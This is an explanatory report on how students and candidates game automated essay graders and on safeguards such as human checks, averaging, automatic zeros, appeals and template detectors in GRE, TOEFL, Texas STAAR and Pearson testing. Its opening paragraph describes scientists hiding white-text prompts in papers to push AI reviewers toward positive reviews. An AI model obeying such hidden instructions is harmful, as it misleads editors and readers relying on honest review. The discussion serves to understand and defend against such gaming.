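In the summer of 2025, journalists and researchers discovered that some scientists had done much the same thing to AI systems that review papers. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that scientists had hidden instructions in white text or tiny fonts, mostly in computer science papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv, whose instructions ranged from a demand for a positive review to a detailed outline of the praise. It is unclear how well these instructions worked. A Dutch news agency tried one and found that it worked, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, but a small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect, since the model praised the papers anyway. Some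 scientists took this risk even though, unlike the students in Taiwan, they had professional reputations to lose.

### Gaming that nobody detects

An experiment can measure how many marks a trick adds, but only a real course can show whether students use it and what they do when the staff respond. The Darmstadt students had no reason to hide their tricks, unlike the Edgenuity pupil who limited their use of keywords. The Taiwanese course also showed that a student can gain a point or more just by trying again, which an experiment with one fixed grading per answer would miss.

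The weakness of field evidence is that successful gaming leaves few traces. Suppose that a share r of students use a trick, that a check catches a share d of them, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the honest students. The share of the class that it flags is then

r × d + (1 − r) × f

If a check flags 44% of a class, the true rate depends heavily on how accurate the check is.

| Tricks caught (d) | Honest students wrongly flagged (f) | True rate (r) |
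|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 43% |
| 60% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 25% | 27% |

In Taiwan, the students' own reports make the last two cases unlikely. Most courses have no such reports. If the Purdue instructor caught half of the students who submitted other people's code and accused nobody wrongly, the true rate was between 20% and 40%.

Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* reports that 72% of AI-graded assignments passed on the first attempt, compared with 88% of those graded by other learners, and that learners made more attempts under AI grading. These figures don't show whether learners were improving their work, testing what the grader would accept, or resubmitting in the hope of a luckier score.

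Having people read a random sample of answers, as in Ljubljana, doesn't depend on students being honest or on the grader detecting deception. But the readers need to see the same text as the model, including any white text, and even then they can't tell an answer that a student has rerun 80 times from one graded once.

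## How large testing programmes guard machine scoring

Large testing programmes also have people read some of the answers, as the Ljubljana course did, but they score millions of them and much more depends on the results. Candidates can't keep rerunning the grader, as the students in Taiwan did, so they need a trick they can prepare in advance. Memorised templates fit almost any essay question and are probably the main kind of gaming these programmes face. They are fluent and mostly free of errors, so a safeguard that only catches gibberish does little against them.

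### A reader and a machine for every essay

ETS has used e-rater to check human scores on GRE essays. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the design, in which a person and e-rater both score the essay. If the two scores are close enough, the candidate gets the person's score. If not, a second person scores the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. E-rater's score never counts towards the result, so a candidate gains nothing from a trick that fools only the program. Cahill and colleagues note that essays e-rater flags as odd typically go to a person as well.

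Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and machine scores. PrepScholar, a test-preparation site, describes the GRE as averaging the two when they "closely agree" and bringing in a second reader when they don't. This lets some gaming through. Suppose a trick raises the machine's score x points above the reader's, and the programme calls a second reader when the gap exceeds t. If the readers agree with each other, the candidate's gain is

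x/2 if x ≤ t

0 if x > t

Some protection comes from averaging the human and machine scores only when they differ by at most a set threshold, and ignoring the machine's score otherwise. If the threshold is one point and the two scores would have matched, a trick that adds one point to the machine's score raises the final score by half a point, while a trick that adds three points has no effect. Crude tricks are therefore the least useful. Averaging can also make scores less dependent on one reader's mood, but an honest candidate whose unusual style confuses the machine can lose up to half a point.

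ETS researchers also tested the effect of faulty machine scoring. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater's scores, as if they had trained it on a weaker group of candidates. The need for second readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement between the final writing scores improved, probably because more essays got a second reader. Faults in a machine used only as a check therefore mainly add to the testing organisation's costs.

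Both designs depend on the human reader not being fooled. Readers often accept a template the first time they see it, and a second reader who hasn't seen it before is no more likely to catch it. If the reader and the machine both give a templated essay a 5, their agreement looks like confirmation and nobody reads the essay again.

### English tests at a centre or at home

According to the independent website TOEFL Resources, a person and a machine used to score every response on the TOEFL, ETS's English test. ETS changed the test on 21 January 2026. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) states that an AI engine scores the writing and speaking responses, while human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". It does not specify what share of responses people read or what triggers a human reading. Another ETS document, quoted by TOEFL Resources,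 states that human raters "review a sample of the machine-scored responses", though the site's author found the wording vague. If most responses now get only a machine score, a trick that fools the program will usually work even if a human rater would have caught it.

ETS's *TOEFL iBT Writing for an Academic Discussion Rubrics* (2023) gives a zero to a response that is copied entirely from the question, is unrelated to it, or consists of random keystrokes. A response gets the lowest score above zero if most of its coherent language comes from the question. Neither rule covers a template, because the candidate takes it from elsewhere and adds a few words on the topic.

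Candidates can also take the TOEFL at home. Human proctors watch them, and software monitors the computer and alerts the proctors to unusual behaviour or room conditions, according to ETS's *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview* (2026). These candidates may take notes only with an erasable marker, on a whiteboard or a sheet of paper inside a transparent cover. These measures make it harder to copy a template from a hidden sheet or paste in text from a chatbot, but they can't stop a candidate from using a memorised template.

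A candidate can also have a chatbot write a template to memorise before the test. ETS found that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. The essays did very well on language features even when their ideas were limited. A candidate who memorises such prose might be overscored in the same way.

### Texas and the quarter that people read

Since December 2023, Texas has used a trained program to score answers on STAAR, the state's school examinations. More than 3.2 million students took the STAAR reading and English tests in spring 2026. The program scores first. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people then score at least 25% of the answers, and their scores always replace the program's.

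The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the actual shares, which the table shows for 3.2 million essays. The 6.5 million short answers had a similar share of human scores but far fewer automatic zeros.

| Final score | Reason | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Random selection | 9.0% |
| Human | Low confidence in the machine's score | 16.5% |
| Human | Unfamiliar vocabulary or unusual scores | 3.7% |
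| Automatic zero | Blank, a refusal, mostly Spanish, under nine words, repetitive or copied | About 10% |
| Machine | None of the above | About 61% |

The confidence estimate predicts whether a person would give the same score. It is based on earlier essays that both people and the program had scored, so it may well be high for a trick that hardly anyone used in those essays. Random selection is then the only safeguard, and about nine in ten students who use the trick keep the points. However, the random sample contained 291,526 essays, so if one student in 1,000 used the same trick, human readers would see about 290 examples. That would give the state a good chance of discovering the trick, even though random selection hardly deters any one student.

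During the testing period, the state also retrains the program on some of the randomly selected essays, about 6,300 per question in 2024. It then rescores all the answers. If 1% of students used the same trick and readers marked it down, the sample for each question would contain about 60 examples, and the program might learn to mark it down too. But the developers first remove essays that readers have labelled as off-topic, copied or otherwise unscorable, so the program can't learn from the most blatant tricks. They also leave these essays out when they measure agreement, so the kappas of 0.81 to 0.92 between machine and human essay scores don't measure how well the program handles odd answers.

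The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, retrains the program and rescores the affected answers if the program stops matching human scores well enough.

### Wrong flags and automatic zeros

According to the 2023 rules, odd answers go to human readers. In 2024, only three of the nine types that the program flagged did. The other six got an automatic zero, including essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the reading passage or the question. Under that copying rule alone, 3.9% of essays, or about 125,000, got zeros. The share was 5.4% among third-graders, some of whom may have been struggling to write rather than trying to deceive.

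Nobody read these essays before they got a zero, so the number of wrong zeros is unknown. Results from flags that did send essays to human readers suggest that the number depends heavily on the rule. Expert readers gave zeros to between 97% and 100% of the answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary. But they gave at least some credit for ideas to about 72% of the 29,689 essays flagged for unusual scores, a category that includes very short essays with surprisingly high marks. Automatic zeros for that group would have harmed more than 21,000 students.

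Even a very accurate flag harms some students if nobody checks the answers it marks. The developers suggested that answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary might no longer need a human reader. But about 3% of the 1,868 third-grade essays with that flag earned credit for ideas, so without one, around 55 children would have lost points they deserved.

### Appeals in Texas

A Texas school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, but it pays $50 if the score doesn't rise. Requests about reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). In 2026, more than 13,300 of the requests, or about 21%, led to a higher score. If the state charged for all the others, districts paid about $2.5 million.

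People had originally given 42% of those 13,300 scores, so the machine wasn't responsible for all of the increases. People score only about a quarter of the answers, though these include many borderline ones. Ordinary disagreement between readers probably explains some of the increases. In the 2024 random sample, two readers gave an essay the same score for ideas only 60% to 69% of the time. The agency doesn't allow a rescore to lower a score, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so a district that appeals keeps the better of two results. Students in Taiwan gained in the same way by rerunning their grader.

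Waiting for a rescore can still hurt an honest student. In 2025, the new scores arrived weeks after the end of the school year, and some students spent that time believing they had failed. At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests sent for rescoring came back with higher scores, and seven students moved from failing to passing. One could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and others no longer had to take remedial English.

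Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays, free of charge, when a student is one point below the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. In Northside, a large district in San Antonio, the process affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Automatic rescoring helps students whose scores were slightly too low, but it does not catch a student whose trick raised their score just past the cutoff, because it covers only scores just below the cutoff.

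### Australia's postponed plan

Australia planned to complete a move to machine scoring by 2020 for the persuasive and narrative essays in NAPLAN, the national tests for Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Les Perelman, whose BABEL experiments had turned him against machine scoring of high-stakes writing, opposed the plan, and the education ministers postponed it indefinitely.

Cahill and colleagues, who work on e-rater, treat the Australian case as a sign that testing bodies must justify each use of a machine score. They accept that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and believe developers should fix weaknesses as outside critics find them. This is a reasonable way to improve a grader, but it does not help students who take the test before a weakness is found.

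Human marking avoids tricks that work only on machines, but it is expensive. The Texas agency estimates that having people score all its essays would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Human marking would also do little about a template that readers don't recognise.

### Detecting memorised essays

A program can compare each essay with every known template, which a human reader can't do from memory. Samant and colleagues, most of whom work for the owner of the Pearson Test of English, built such a detector for that test. Experts had labelled 319 essays as containing little or no templated text, some, or a lot, and the detector had to identify the essays with a lot. The researchers trained it on 213 of the essays and tested it on the other 106.

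The detector first cuts the known templates into shorter pieces, because candidates often combine pieces from several. It then moves along the essay a few words at a time, looking for close matches with these pieces or with the question. From the matches, it calculates the number and percentage of words that came from the templates, from the question, and from neither. Words from neither are probably the candidate's own. A random forest, the method behind ETS's BABEL detector, uses these six numbers to decide whether to flag the essay.

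A neural network trained on the essays themselves might have memorised the templates in the training set. With this design, Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining anything.

On the test essays, the detector caught 32 of the 55 with a lot of templated text, or 58%, and flagged none of the other 51. Some of the 23 it missed used templates that weren't on its list, and others contained less templated text than the essays it flagged with confidence. In training it had wrongly flagged four of 103 essays, but all four contained some templated text.

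The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 51 essays are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A true false-alarm rate of almost 6% would produce none in 51 essays about one time in 20. Even a much lower rate could matter. Suppose 5% of candidates rely heavily on templates, and the detector catches 58% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. About a quarter of the flags would then be wrong. Pearson has people check a sample of the flagged essays before deciding how sensitive to make the detector.

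The labels are also uncertain. The researchers had lost the data on how well the experts agreed because of a company data-retention rule. In the separate exercise, two readings matched for 77% of essays, but the kappa was only 0.45.

Each new version of the detector caught more templated essays at first, but the detection rate fell over the following months. The researchers looked at recent essays and social media and found that many candidates had switched to new templates rather than giving them up. Influencers were telling candidates that the "algorithm had changed". The researchers responded by adding templates from the internet and developing a way to discover new ones automatically. A template that a chatbot writes for a single candidate would be harder to find, since no other essay contains it.

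Even so, the detector seems to have changed the advice candidates get. Online videos increasingly tell them to address the question, put more than single words into the gaps and avoid mistakes in the text they add. A candidate who follows all this advice has to write a fair amount of correct English, so gaming now takes more effort and, in terms of the payoff inequality, has less of an advantage over honest work.

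### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What a trick can still gain | Cost to honest students |
|---|---|---|
| The machine only checks a human score | Nothing, unless it also fools the reader | Very little |
| Average of human and machine | Up to half the permitted gap | The machine's errors can lower a score by as much |
| Human score for a random tenth | About 90% of the original gain on average | Very little |
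| Automatic zero for copied text | Nothing if the rule catches it | A wrong zero, with an appeal as the remedy |
| Template detector | The full gain if the template is new | Some wrong flags, which people need to check |
| Appeals that can only raise a score | The full original gain | Weeks of waiting and perhaps a fee |

The first safeguard is the strongest against tricks that fool only machines, and the template detector covers its main gap. High-stakes programmes have good reason to use both.

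A single teacher can copy some of these measures. Reading every essay would protect a class of 30, but the automatic grader would then save hardly any time. It is better to read a random selection, let the teacher's mark stand for those essays, and tell students in advance. The teacher can also read all the very short, repetitive or heavily copied answers, which ordinary software can find, before giving anyone a zero. For borderline grades, it makes sense to read the essays just above the line as well as those just below, because a successful trick may have put a student above it. Students should also be able to appeal their grades for free.

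A teacher can look for templates by searching for long phrases that several students share, including students from previous years. Shared phrases can have an innocent explanation, such as a model paragraph from a lesson, so the teacher should ask before accusing anyone. The confidence estimates and repeated retraining that large programmes use are less practical for a teacher because they need thousands of human-scored answers. A teacher who uses a language-model grader also needs a filter for hidden instructions.

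### Missing figures on gaming

Few programmes publish how much gaming they find. Samant and colleagues graph how often their detector flagged essays over several months, but they removed the percentages and dates to protect company information. Texas publishes much more than most, yet its count of copied and repetitive answers includes those from students who were confused or made little effort, as well as those who meant to deceive.

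The random sample could provide a better estimate. In Texas in 2024, machine and human scores for an essay's ideas or language differed by two or more points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question. Essays with tricks that raised the machine's score but didn't fool the reader would be among those the machine scored too high. If readers recorded why they gave those essays lower scores, the state could publish how many involved a trick and how many points the trick added.
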